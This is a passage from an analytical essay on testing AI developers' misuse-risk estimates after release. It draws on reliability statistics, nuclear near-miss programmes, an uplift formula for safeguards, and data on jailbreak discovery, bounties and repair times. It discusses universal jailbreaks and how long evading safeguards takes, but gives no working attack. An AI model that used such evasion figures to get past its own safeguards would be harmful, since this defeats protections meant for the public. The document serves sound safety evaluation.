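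A single failure weighs heavily in this method. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive the worst case for an assessor who divides the possible failure rates into ranges and gives each range a probability. After one failure, the worst-case prior is one that assigns all of the lowest range's probability to a failure rate of exactly zero, which the failure has ruled out. That probability then no longer supports the assessor's case for reliability, however long the system runs without another failure.

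Years without serious harm can be even weaker evidence if they are not independent. Attacks might come in waves, for instance after a new technique spreads. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that when prior evidence is weak and successive runs may be correlated, a cautious assessor's confidence can eventually fall as successful runs accumulate, because the assessor may take them as a sign that the system is not quite good enough.

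Aircraft makers avoid part of the problem by claiming less at first. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) explains that certifying a new type of aircraft requires confidence only in its first six months, when few are flying, rather than in its whole working life. Six safe months then support a claim about the next six, when the fleet is larger. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a similar scheme for self-driving cars, which uses conservative Bayesian inference to decide how far ahead one can safely predict.

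A developer could likewise release a model to vetted customers before opening it to everyone. This would limit the damage from a mistake, but a trial without incidents would provide little evidence about attackers, whom the vetting is meant to exclude. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a software product's reliability in one environment can't be inferred from its reliability in another. AI developers also repair their safeguards frequently, and Littlewood and Strigini note that a repair can introduce a new fault, so the record from before the repair no longer fully applies.

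In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) found their basic message still valid, although faster computers had made far more simulated testing possible. They denied having set a fixed numerical limit, since the limit depends on the system and on what evidence people can collect about it. They wrote that if the evidence cannot support a requirement, one option is to openly set a less demanding one, as a political decision about acceptable risk, without overstating the evidence. For an AI developer, that would mean admitting that a figure such as 0.1% is mainly a judgement, and that a few years without recorded serious harm have not confirmed it.

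### Near misses

If catastrophes are too rare to count, one can count events that came close. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has done this since 1979 in its Accident Sequence Precursor Program. A precursor is an event that did not damage a reactor's core but could have if other things had also gone wrong. In July 2024, for example, a reactor at the South Texas Project lost its outside power supply and shut down, and its emergency generators started. Analysts used a model of the plant to estimate that such an event had about a four in a million chance of ending in core damage. An event generally counts as a precursor if that chance is at least one in a million (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2024).

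Analysts can add up these scores and divide by the reactors' total years of operation to estimate how often core damage should occur. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, reports that the programme's first study reviewed about 19,400 reports and found 169 precursors from 1969 to 1979. Those precursors implied 2.3 severe accidents per 1,000 reactor-years. The precursors from 1980 and 1981, after the Three Mile Island accident had led to many changes, implied 0.16. Nobody could have detected such an improvement in two years by counting accidents.

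Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018) used both methods in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* to check the industry's stated probabilities. Guidelines set a limit for new plants of one core-damage accident per 100,000 reactor-years. At that rate, the world's 15,000 reactor-years of experience should have produced 0.15 accidents. There were five, counting the three reactors at Fukushima separately, and the chance of five or more would have been about one in two million. If Fukushima counts as one accident, the total is three, and the chance of at least three is about one in 2,000. Excluding Chernobyl as well, because its design was so different, leaves two, and the chance of at least two is one in 100. Most of these reactors were also older, and the limit for old plants is ten times higher. At that limit, the chance of five or more accidents would have been about 2%.

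Wheatley and colleagues found that the US precursors supported current estimates of less than one accident per 10,000 reactor-years for American plants. This is not a fully independent check, because analysts score precursors with the same kind of model that produces the estimates. But near misses can also show what the models leave out. About 30% of the significant US precursors between 2000 and 2010 involved events that the regulator's models had not captured. A safety case for an AI model also depends on a complete list of the ways things can go wrong, and near misses could expose gaps in that list long before a catastrophe does.

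Even with good data, the number of near misses is a poor measure of risk. Hunter (2025), in *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, counts 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the fewest in any ten-year period since the programme began. Two of them account for about 65% of the total risk, so on average each carried more than 60 times as much risk as each of the other 72. A regulator that missed only those two would have counted nearly all the precursors but missed most of the risk. Comparisons over time are difficult too. Sattison advises against reading overall risk trends from the programme's reports, because the criteria for selecting events and the models for scoring them have changed so much.

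AI developers could record a near miss whenever a user gets past the safeguards and obtains dangerous help before the developer bans the account. Suppose a developer claims a 0.1% yearly chance of catastrophe and finds four such users in a year. If each had a one in 10,000 chance of going on to cause a catastrophe, the total is 0.04%, which is compatible with the claim. If each had a one in 1,000 chance, the total is 0.4%, which contradicts it. The developer also has to divide these totals by the fraction of such users it detects. If it finds only a quarter of them, the totals become 0.16% and 1.6%, and both exceed the claim.

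Nuclear analysts have better grounds for their scores. They can use counts of past failures and tests to estimate how often an emergency generator fails to start. Nobody has comparable records of how often people who obtain dangerous answers from a model go on to build a weapon. The law also requires nuclear operators to report failures, and inspectors work permanently at every plant, so Sattison considers compliance "virtually absolute". Would-be attackers don't report their failed attempts. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission leaves security-related reports out of the precursor programme, so even the programme's long experience covers equipment failures and human error, not deliberate attempts to cause harm.

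### Harms that happen often

Counting works much better for cyber intrusions and fraud because they are common. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked forecasters about financial losses from cybercrime and about a catastrophe that would kill more than 10% of the world's population. Researchers can score the loss forecasts as soon as the figures come in. Each year without a catastrophe, a catastrophe forecast of well under 1% would get almost the same score as one ten times lower.

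More frequent harms would test the estimates much faster. Multiplying the two estimates of 0.3% and 1.5% a year by 1,000 gives 3 and 15 expected serious intrusions a year to which a model contributes. Three months without an intrusion would then favour the lower estimate by 20 to 1, whereas the original estimates would require about 250 years without one. Larger counts also make smaller errors detectable. If a developer correctly predicted at most 100 cases in a year and the cases were independent, the chance of investigators confirming 150 or more would be about two in a million.

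Fraud cases are often not independent, because one gang may use the same script on many victims. If every gang in this example has ten victims, the developer's prediction amounts to at most 10 gangs, and investigators found 15. They would find at least that many about 8% of the time even if the prediction were right. The developer should therefore predict the number of campaigns, or at least say in advance how it will treat cases from the same campaign.

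Counts of all fraud also test the estimate less precisely than counts of the cases in which people used the model. Suppose a country has 10,000 frauds a month and the model adds 1%. The extra 100 cases would be no larger than the ordinary random variation from month to month. Over a year, the extra 1,200 would be more than three times the random variation, but investigators could attribute them to the model only if nothing else had changed the amount of fraud by even 1%. Total counts can therefore refute a claim that a model adds little to fraud only if the claim is badly wrong. To detect smaller errors, investigators have to trace individual cases to the model.

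When counts of harm can test an estimate, as they may for fraud, a developer can check far more than the overall figure. It can see whether months with more jailbreaks are followed by more fraud, which is the comparison between leading and lagging metrics that UL 4600 recommends for vehicles. It can also check whether its forecasts are calibrated. None of this directly tests its estimate for biological weapons, because the attackers, their skills and the obstacles they face are different. But the two estimates may share some components, such as how quickly staff notice and close a jailbreak. If the fraud counts show that the developer was wrong about one of these components, it should correct that component in both estimates.

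## Splitting the estimate into parts that can be checked

A developer can measure several of the things that affect misuse risk, such as how quickly staff close a jailbreak, without waiting for a catastrophe. To see how such a measurement affects the overall estimate, the developer needs a formula that connects the two. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) provides one, called an uplift model. It uses the number of people who try to cause harm, their chances of success and how much time safeguards add to their attempts to calculate how much expected harm an AI assistant adds each year.

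### The safety case around the formula

The paper's example is a hypothetical developer whose model, without safeguards, could help novices make a dangerous pathogen. The developer's main claim is that, with safeguards, the expected harm from its assistant stays below a set limit. It supports this with three narrower claims. The first is that the assistant could exceed the limit only by helping novices along one particular pathway. The second is that the safeguards and the developer's rules for responding to new evidence keep the risk from that pathway below the limit. The third is that the safeguards will stay in place for as long as the product is available.

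Most of the evidence concerns how well the safeguards work. Hired testers, called a red team, try to get a set of harmful requests answered, and the developer records how long they take. The developer can safely infer what attackers could do from these times only if the requests resemble those attackers would make, the safeguards tested are no stronger than those in the public product, the testers are more capable than novices, and the model behaves in the test as it does in ordinary use. The developer tests account bans separately and adds the delay they would cause.

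Clymer and colleagues list only expert assessment as evidence for several of the claims, including that only one pathway matters, that the test requests are representative, and that the inputs to the formula err on the side of caution. A red team could do its job perfectly and still not expose a mistake in these judgements, so observations after release may be the first real test of them. In *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the UK AI Security Institute, some of whose staff co-wrote Clymer and colleagues' paper, describes that paper as one of several ways to make the argument and expects developers to revise such a safety case as new pathways and jailbreaks appear.

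### The formula

Let *a* be the expected number of attempts a year, and D the expected damage from each attempt that succeeds. Clymer and colleagues define a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and they count an attempt only if a novice spends more than two weeks on it. People give up at different points, so the time they invest, T, is a random variable, and f(t) is its probability density. Someone who invests time t succeeds with probability p(t). The expected damage per year is then

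R = *a* × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where the integral runs from zero to infinity and averages the chance of success over everyone who tries. If half of them invest 30 days and have a 0.3% chance, and the other half invest 70 days and have a 0.7% chance, the average is 0.5%.

The success curve p(t) has three versions: p_none for a world without the assistant, p_unguarded for a model with no safeguards, and p_guarded for the model that the developer actually releases. Uplift is the difference in risk between the released model and no model:

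U = R_guarded − R_none.

The paper's equation 2, which gives the risk without AI, contains a misprint. It uses the unguarded model's success curve where the definitions require p_none. As printed, the equation would make uplift equal to the guarded model's risk minus the unguarded model's, which is negative for any safeguard that works.

Experts estimate p_none, and they use tests of the model's abilities to estimate p_unguarded. To get from there to p_guarded, Clymer and colleagues use two more quantities. Q is the number of harmful requests that a novice makes per day with an unguarded model, and E(r) is the safeguard evasion cost, the total time that a user must spend getting past safeguards to have r requests answered. Their equation 4 connects the curves:

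p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q).

Without safeguards, r requests take r/Q days. With safeguards, they take E(r) days longer but give the attacker the same chance of success. Suppose a novice makes four requests a day and evasion adds one day per request. The novice then needs 50 days to make 40 requests with safeguards, and has the same chance of success at that point as after ten days without them. Because E(r) varies from person to person, a developer would apply the equation to each possible value and average the results.

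### An example with a limit

Suppose that ten novices a year make an attempt and spend an average of 50 days on it. Each day of progress adds 0.01 percentage points to their chance of success without AI and 0.06 points with an unguarded model, so they succeed 0.5% of the time without AI and 3% of the time with the unguarded model. With the guarded model, each day of progress takes four requests, and each request takes a day of evasion. Only one day in five is then a day of progress, so they succeed 0.6% of the time. If D is set to one so that the formula counts successes, it gives 0.05 expected successes a year without AI and 0.06 with the guarded model, which means the model adds 0.01 a year.

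Suppose somebody then finds a jailbreak that cuts the time needed to evade safeguards to a quarter of a day per request. Half of each attacker's time is now productive, success rises to 1.5%, and the model adds 0.10 successes a year. If the developer has set a limit of 0.05, the jailbreak makes its previously true claim false, even though nobody has carried out an attack.

A break-even value is the value of one input at which the estimated risk reaches the limit while the other inputs stay fixed. In this example, the risk reaches the limit at a success rate of 1.0% with the guarded model, or at 50 attempts a year. Attempts would have to increase fivefold, but the success rate would reach 1.0% if the time needed to evade the safeguards only halved, from one day per request to half a day. This developer should therefore watch evasion time most closely. It should also distrust the 0.01 figure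 because it is the difference between two larger numbers. If the guarded success rate were 0.7% instead of 0.6%, the uplift would double.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, calculate a break-even value for cyberattacks. For each kind of attack, they multiply the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm per success, and subtract the harm expected without AI. They then scale the result by how freely people can access the model. With their central figures, a developer wanting to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5% of what it would be if anyone could use the model through a public interface. They call this an audit target and do not claim that any existing restriction meets it. To check it, an auditor would need to know, among other things, how often identity checks accept people they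 should reject, how often users bypass monitoring, and how often people get access through someone else.

The 1.5% break-even value depends heavily on a baseline estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. If the added harm grows in proportion to that baseline, the break-even value could range from about 7.5% at the low end of the interval to 0.75% at the high end. Anterola and colleagues also chose their own illustrative figures for the effect of restricting access.

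### Six assumptions and what would contradict them

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind their formula and acknowledge that some are false. They argue that a developer can make all of them conservative, so that any errors overstate the risk. An observation therefore counts against the safety case only if it shows that an assumption understated the risk. If a developer assumed 50 attempts a year and there were only ten, its number would be wrong, but its product would be safer than it had claimed.

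Only attempts of at least two weeks count towards *a*, on the assumption that novices cannot succeed in less time. A novice who succeeded within a few days would contradict this assumption, and trial participants who got through the hardest stages that quickly would cast doubt on it. Because shorter attempts are excluded, even a large increase in them would leave the estimate unchanged.

They also assume a fixed number of attempts, spread evenly over the year. If eight of the year's ten attempts began in the three months after a universal jailbreak became public, the attempts would almost certainly not be evenly spread, because an even spread would produce such a cluster with a chance of only about 1 in 2,400. The number of attempts may also depend on the AI model, if people try because they think it will help them. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025)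 allows for this in a model of epidemics started by lone attackers. In one scenario, AI coaches people in both the laboratory work and the planning. The share of people with a science or engineering bachelor's degree who could make a virus rises from about 1% to 11%, and those who could do it become twice as likely to try. Together with similar changes for other groups, this raises the yearly probability of an epidemic from 0.15% to about 1.0%.

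The break-even value depends heavily on whether the model caused the extra attempts. The formula uses the same *a* with and without AI, so if attempts doubled to 20, it would give 0.02 added successes a year. But if the ten extra people tried only because of the model, there would be 0.05 successes a year without it and 0.12 with it, so the model would add 0.07, which is over the limit. If the model causes all the extra attempts, the break-even value falls from 50 attempts to about 17. Investigators therefore have to find out why people tried as well as how many did.

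Another assumption is that attempts are independent. Investigators would have reason to doubt this if they found several attackers using the same jailbreak or passing on the same laboratory instructions. Sharing does not change the expected number of successes unless what one attacker learns improves the next one's chances.

Clymer and colleagues also assume that the assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt requires. Evidence that it had led attackers to choose a deadlier agent, or persuaded them to try at all, would contradict this. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) modelled nine kinds of cyberattack and estimated the effect of AI on the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance of success and the damage per attack. All four contributed to the added risk, and none was consistently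 the most important. Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one of the nine scenarios, and language models simulating experts estimated it for the rest, so the result gives reason to doubt the assumption for cybercrime but does not refute it.

Equation 4 also assumes that novices make the same requests, in the same order, as they would to an unguarded model. This assumption would be wrong if logs showed users skipping refused questions or taking them to another company's model. Suppose that, of 40 requests, 30 are answered freely and ten take four days each to get past the safeguards. The evasion cost is 40 days, as in the example, but an attacker who finds those ten answers in a textbook avoids all of it. The equation also gives wrong results when safeguards are very strong. If the evasion cost were 20 days per request, a person with 50 days would get only two requests answered,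 and the equation would give them a lower chance of success than someone with no AI. That person would actually stop using the model, so a developer should treat p_none as the minimum.

The last assumption is that novices aim for a fixed number of requests per day and would gain little from more. It would be false if people who sent hundreds of requests a day, perhaps with automated tools, made much faster progress. Clymer and colleagues recommend setting this number, Q, at an upper bound as a precaution, which works when a developer tests how much a user can extract before staff patch a jailbreak. In equation 4, however, a higher Q means novices must do more evading for each day of progress, which makes the safeguards appear stronger if p_unguarded stays the same. If novices in the example needed only two requests a day to make the same progress, the safeguards would delay them half as long,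 and the risk would reach the limit.

### Which signal tests which input

The table lists the main kinds of evidence available after release and the input that each one tests. The last column shows how much that input would have to change in the example for the added risk to reach 0.05 successes a year.

| Signal after release | Input it tests | Value at which the example reaches its limit |
|---|---|---|
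| Attempts found through abuse reports, account bans and threat intelligence | Attempts per year, *a* | 50, or about 17 if the model prompted the extra ones |
| Time that testers need to get harmful requests answered | Evasion cost, E(r) | Half a day per request |
| Logs of accounts banned for misuse | Request rate, Q | Two requests a day |
| Trials comparing people with and without the model | Success curves, p_unguarded and p_none | 5% with the unguarded model, or 0.1% without AI |
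| Investigations of real incidents | Time invested, T, and damage, D | 250 days on average, or five times the assumed damage |
| Audits of whether safeguards were running | Whether the tested E(r) applied in practice | All safeguards off for about two months of the year |
| Counts of successful attacks | The whole product | 0.10 a year in total, instead of 0.06 |

The table includes a lower success rate without AI because it makes the model's contribution larger. A developer that overestimates what novices can do unaided will therefore underestimate the model's uplift.

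Some of these inputs are much easier to test than others. It would take 75 years without a successful attack to favor a rate of 0.06 a year over 0.10 by a likelihood ratio of 20. Investigators could test an estimate of attempts much sooner. If they detect one attempt in five, they should record about two a year if there are really ten, and about ten if there are 50. The probability of recording six or more in a year is less than 2% in the first case and about 93% in the second. But this works only if they know their detection probability. If they detect 60% of attempts, they should expect six records from only ten attempts. Murray and colleagues found little data on cyberattackers and their attempts, because attackers don't publish it and victims can report only the attacks they notice.

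Success rates are harder to test. To distinguish 0.6% from 1.0% reliably, researchers would have to observe about 2,800 attempts, or 280 years' worth. Instead, they have to run trials of separate tasks and judge how the tasks combine. Testers can measure the evasion cost again whenever the safeguards change, which is useful because it is the input with the least room for error in the example.

Splitting the estimate can expose mistakes even before release. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) secretly replaced three of twelve probabilities and their justifications with false ones, then asked a cybersecurity expert to review all twelve. The expert objected to all three false ones. This was only one reviewer, but it would be difficult to run the same test on a rating such as "very low", which has no separate figures to dispute.

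### When every part passes and the whole is wrong

A developer's estimate could be false even if every input in the table is correct, because the formula covers only novices on a single pathway. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), organised groups can pool their skills and equipment, and insiders can get around identity checks and monitoring, which makes a model's safeguards less effective against them. If insiders added 0.06 successes a year to the 0.01 in the example, the total would exceed the limit even though the estimate for novices was correct.

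Risk analysts can allow for this with a "leak" term, the probability that attackers succeed in a way the model does not describe. In the *Methodology*, Murray and colleagues acknowledge that this term is important but set it to zero for simplicity. They also point out that splitting an estimate more finely can make the problem worse. An expert estimating how likely a government's hackers are to break into a network can draw on knowledge of many routes. If the expert instead estimates a few named routes separately, the combined figure leaves out all the others.

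For dangers with many pathways to harm, Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers test an especially easy task, such as one close to harmless uses. If users cannot jailbreak the model for that task, they probably cannot do so for harder ones. The developer would still need evidence that the task is among the easiest. After release, an incident that fits none of the known pathways would be the clearest sign that the developer missed one. The monitor for unpredicted losses that Ratiu and colleagues proposed would also help reveal missed pathways.

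The inputs can also depend on each other. Suppose attempts succeed 1.5% of the time if they begin during the five weeks of the year when a universal jailbreak is circulating, and 0.5% of the time otherwise. The success rate averaged over the year is about 0.6%, and there are still ten attempts a year, so both inputs match the developer's estimates. If the attempts are spread evenly, the model adds 0.01 successes a year. But if six of the ten begin during those five weeks, it adds 0.06, because attackers chose the time when the model was most useful. Investigators could detect this by recording whether a jailbreak was available when each attempt began.

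The published models mostly leave such connections out. Anterola and colleagues neglect correlations between the stages of an attack. The *Methodology* does not measure how the number of attackers varies with their chance of success, although it says one could expect more people to try as the chance rises. Dependence can also lower the risk. In Righetti's model, AI coaching increases the number of people able to make a virus about elevenfold but the probability of an epidemic only about sevenfold. Most of the newly able people are not specialists, and Righetti assumes they are less likely to try.

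Comparing a model's predictions with total harm can catch some of these errors. If a model predicts that AI will increase cyber damage tenfold and consistent yearly figures show no effect, Murray and colleagues would treat that as significant evidence against the model and review its estimates and variables. Like other methods that rely on counting harm, this comparison would help with cybercrime but hardly at all with biological weapons.

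Clymer and colleagues call their formula "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters", but consider it generally more helpful than having no model. Righetti's estimates illustrate the uncertainty, with a 90% range of 0.15% to 13% for the yearly probability of an epidemic with AI coaching, and a range of 100,000 to 10 million for deaths in such an epidemic. Six subject-matter experts and five skilled forecasters reviewed the work, and their median probability was 0.6%, not far from Righetti's 1.0%. This agreement shows that the estimate is not peculiar to Righetti, but the reviewers had no more data on actual attacks than Righetti did.

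A developer can respond to this uncertainty by choosing pessimistic values, but the errors multiply. Doubling the number of attempts, the added chance of success and the damage per success would raise the 0.01 in the example to 0.08, putting the estimate over the limit even if the original figures were right. Clymer and colleagues warn that evaluations this cautious risk "crying wolf".

Uncertainty in one input also makes the break-even values of the others uncertain. With 25 attempts a year instead of ten, the risk would reach the limit if evasion took about 0.8 days per request, rather than half a day. If testers measured 0.7 days, the developer could defend its claim by assuming ten attempts, while a critic could reject it by assuming 25. A developer should therefore publish the other inputs along with the break-even value, before anyone takes the measurement.

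## Jailbreak rates and safeguard tests after release

Once a model is public, people outside the developer start looking for ways around its safeguards, and their results show how well the safeguards work. Testers can measure the share of harmful requests that the model answers, or the hours an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. A developer that pays outsiders to report jailbreaks can count the reports and payouts and record how long each repair takes. Anyone can search the internet for jailbreaks that already work.

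In the uplift model, these measurements can test E(r), the evasion cost of getting r requests answered. One can split it into two parts:

E(r) = F + c × r,

where F is the time it takes to find or obtain a jailbreak and c is the extra time it takes to make the jailbreak work on each request. Expert hours measure F for a skilled person who starts from nothing. A public jailbreak reduces F to the length of an internet search. A repair forces users to spend F again, so evasion costs less in a long project if repairs are slow. The share of requests answered affects c, because it determines how often a user has to retry, but it doesn't show how long each attempt takes. Bounty payouts and reports do not enter the formula. They show how hard people are looking, which one has to know before drawing conclusions from a lack of jailbreaks.

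### Expert hours and bounties

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) contains figures for both parts of the effort. In a public challenge, participants tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a model behind an early version of the company's classifiers. Of the 339 people who succeeded with the first question, four got answers to all eight. Anthropic estimates that each of the four needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. After getting seven answers, they still needed at least three more hours for the last one, so c was substantial.

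HackerOne, which hosted the challenge, reports in *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* that only one of the four winning teams had a universal jailbreak. Another team's jailbreak was borderline universal, and the other two teams used several separate jailbreaks. The 50 hours is therefore not a measure of the time needed to find a universal jailbreak. Anthropic also warned that the classifiers it later deployed might be easier to beat, because they were smaller and designed to block fewer harmless requests.

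Anthropic tests its deployed classifiers with a bug bounty, in which hackers try to get eight biological questions answered. The top reward for a universal jailbreak was $25,000 in May 2025 and $45,000 by February 2026, when Anthropic reported an average of more than 100 active hackers a month. It had earlier calculated that $26,000 for 50 hours of work comes to $520 an hour, a rate at which $45,000 would pay for about 87 hours. But a higher reward does not prove that jailbreaks have become harder to find, since the company may want more people to look. The number of reports is also ambiguous, because it can rise when the safeguards get worse or when more hackers join, and it can fall when hackers sell their jailbreaks elsewhere. Anthropic therefore has contractors watch black markets for signs that universal jailbreaks are worth more than it pays.

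Experts at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) attack models from many companies. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), AISI reports finding universal jailbreaks for every system it tested. It also compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert took 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak that worked for biological misuse on the older model. The newer model required a new jailbreak and more than seven hours, about 40 times as much effort. But some recent models were still vulnerable to basic, widely available jailbreaks, and even the better protected ones were often much easier to jailbreak for purposes other than biological misuse.

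The results from 2026 vary even more. In January, Anthropic reported that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for its newest classifiers. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the think tank CNAS, reports that this testing involved more than 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts. If every hour had the same small chance of success, this would imply with 95% confidence that finding a universal jailbreak takes more than about 570 hours on average. Yet in April, AISI found one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. OpenAI's safeguards may have been weaker, but the testers' skill may also explain part of the difference, because AISI had developed a much stronger search method in February.

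In July, the research organisation FAR.AI tested how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that less than $300 was enough for Grok 4.5 and for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 withstood the tests.

### Public jailbreaks and repair times

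In May 2025, Anthropic predicted that a universal jailbreak would be publicly known on at most one day in five to ten. It compared this prediction with the outcome in its February 2026 Risk Report, and reported that it had not become aware of any publicly known universal jailbreak since May. Its contractors had also found none in private online spaces, although the company concedes that they may not have gotten into the right ones.

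If each public jailbreak stayed open for ten days and one was available one day in ten, there would have been about 2.7 of them on average in those nine months, and the chance of seeing none would be about 7%. If one was available one day in five, again for ten days each, the chance would be less than 1%. So the record fits the prediction and suggests that its upper end was too pessimistic, provided that Anthropic would have noticed a public jailbreak. It probably would have, since it counts a jailbreak as publicly known only if people can readily find it with an internet search. For the same reason, the record provides little evidence about jailbreaks that circulate privately.

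In its 2025 report, Anthropic expected that it could often fix a jailbreak in one to ten days by adjusting the classifiers, while deeper flaws might take weeks or months. In one experiment, it retrained a classifier on variations of known attacks, which cut the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%. Making the new classifier took less than an hour and evaluating it took another hour or two, although deployment could add days. But by February 2026, Anthropic had taken longer than it had hoped to fix the jailbreaks that hackers and outside testers had reported privately, and it was still working on the most recent one.

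Slow repairs put the prediction at risk even though no jailbreak has become public. The share of days with a working public jailbreak is roughly the number of public jailbreaks a year times the days each one keeps working, divided by 365. The limit of one day in five therefore allows seven public jailbreaks a year if repairs take ten days, but only one if they take 60.

Anthropic had also planned to run more powerful classifiers over past conversations, partly to measure how often people discover jailbreaks. It gave this offline monitoring a lower priority because the results were not "actionable enough". That may be reasonable if the aim is to decide what to fix, but the company lost a way to learn about unreported jailbreaks. In July 2026, Anthropic listed offline monitoring among the protections against using Fable 5 for cyberattacks.

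### Why a bare rate misleads

In tests before their release in 2025, Anthropic's classifiers blocked 64.6% and 72.3% of harmful requests in two established question sets, 99.7% in a set of attempted jailbreaks, and 100% in material from the company's own trial about planning an attack. The two low rates are not alarming, because those question sets exclude the most dangerous questions, which the classifiers mainly target. But a developer that published only one of these rates could make the same safeguards look weak or perfect.

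Whether any single jailbreak works on every question matters most, and a block rate may not show this even when the test set is suitable. Anthropic obtained its 99.7% block rate by applying known jailbreaks to 25 biology questions, for a total of 10,000 attempts, so about 30 attempts succeeded. Those might have been isolated flukes, or 25 of them could have come from one universal jailbreak that worked on all 25 questions.

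The rate also depends on who does the testing and what they can see. Anthropic gave government testers direct access to the classifiers' scores, which helped them refine their attacks. Real attackers don't have this help, so such tests should underestimate the time they need. Bounty hunters may be less skilled than the best attackers. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report that AISI is much better at finding new jailbreaks than the company's other channels. If so, a month with few bounty reports is weak evidence that the safeguards are strong.

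Graders must decide how good an answer has to be to count as a success, and a stricter grader would report a lower jailbreak rate for the same safeguards. In the 2025 challenge, graders gave points for specific details. On seven of the eight questions, the jailbroken answers scored lower on average than those of a model without safeguards. Anthropic regards this as evidence that jailbreaks make answers worse, but acknowledges that participants moved on as soon as they had a passing score. AISI, by contrast, reports that its universal jailbreaks extract information almost as accurately as if there were no safeguards. It also cautions that a model's compliance does not show whether its answer is correct or whether a novice could use it.

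A jailbreak rate applies only to the version that testers attacked. In August 2026, Anthropic changed Fable 5's biology safeguards to interfere less with harmless questions. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the system now switches to a weaker model about 85% less often after biology-related queries. The protection against dangerous requests may be intact, but testers have to measure it again to find out. A rate measured with a safeguard on also doesn't apply while that safeguard is off. The Next Web reports that some of Anthropic's filters were off for eleven months.

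### One shared jailbreak or many partial ones

In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies compares a universal jailbreak to a recipe. Once someone shares it, other attackers don't have to spend time finding it themselves.

The hypothetical developer has ten attackers a year, each of whom has 50 days and needs four answers for each day of progress. If an attacker needs 30 days to find a universal jailbreak and then a quarter of a day per request, there is time for ten days of progress. The success rate is then 0.6%, and the model adds 0.01 successes a year. If someone posts the jailbreak online, the other attackers skip the 30 days and make 25 days of progress. Their success rate rises to 1.5%, and the model adds 0.10 successes a year, twice the developer's limit of 0.05.

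Suppose instead that people post many partial jailbreaks, which together get a quarter of the requests answered without further work. The attackers still need 30 days to find a jailbreak for the rest, so they make only about 11 days of progress, and the model adds about 0.02 successes a year. This stays below the limit, but someone who only counted public jailbreaks would consider it the worse case.

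A developer should therefore weight jailbreaks by severity. In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks with four criteria: how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily they can turn it into an attack, and how easily they can obtain it. CNAS proposes similar criteria but also asks whether a jailbreak works only in a single exchange or throughout a long task that the model carries out by itself.

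Anthropic's first criterion can override the others. If a jailbreak gives attackers nothing beyond what they already have, it gets the lowest rating, however broad or public it is. The company gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds the software flaw Log4Shell. This would have been serious in December 2021, before other tools could find the flaw, but today every scanner detects it. This rule makes sense for judging marginal risk, but it means that severity ratings can fall as rival models improve, even if the safeguards fail just as often. To test a claim about safeguards, the developer also has to record each safeguard failure as well as its severity.

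### Forecasting the rarest failures

A model that refuses 1,000 harmful requests in testing may receive millions after release, and it may comply with some of them. Jones, Tong and colleagues (*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, 2025) try to predict these failures from the small test. Because a model can answer the same request differently each time, they measure each request's elicitation probability, the chance that a single answer contains the harmful content. A request that fails a hundred times in a row may still have an elicitation probability of one in 10,000.

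The researchers estimate the highest elicitation probability among n requests as the value that only one request in n reaches. A test with 1,000 requests can estimate this value for n = 100 or n = 1,000, but not for n = 100,000. To extrapolate to larger n, they first convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, shows that under fairly general conditions the highest values of a random quantity follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores follow the Gumbel pattern. If S(ψ) is the fraction of requests that score above ψ, then for high scores

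ln S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where a is negative. Only one request in n scores above ψₙ, so S(ψₙ) = 1/n, and solving for the score gives

ψₙ = −(ln n + b)/a.

The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test, extend it to the number of requests they expect after release, and convert the resulting score back into a probability. (The paper's equation 5 has the wrong sign for b.)

For example, suppose the tenth-highest elicitation probability in a test of 1,000 requests is 10⁻⁶ and the highest is 10⁻⁴. For simplicity, this example fits the line to these two points instead of all ten. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, as n rises from 100 to 1,000, and under the formula it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in n. The forecast probability for the most effective request is therefore about 0.2% among 10,000 requests, 1.7% among 100,000, and 6.5% among a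 million.

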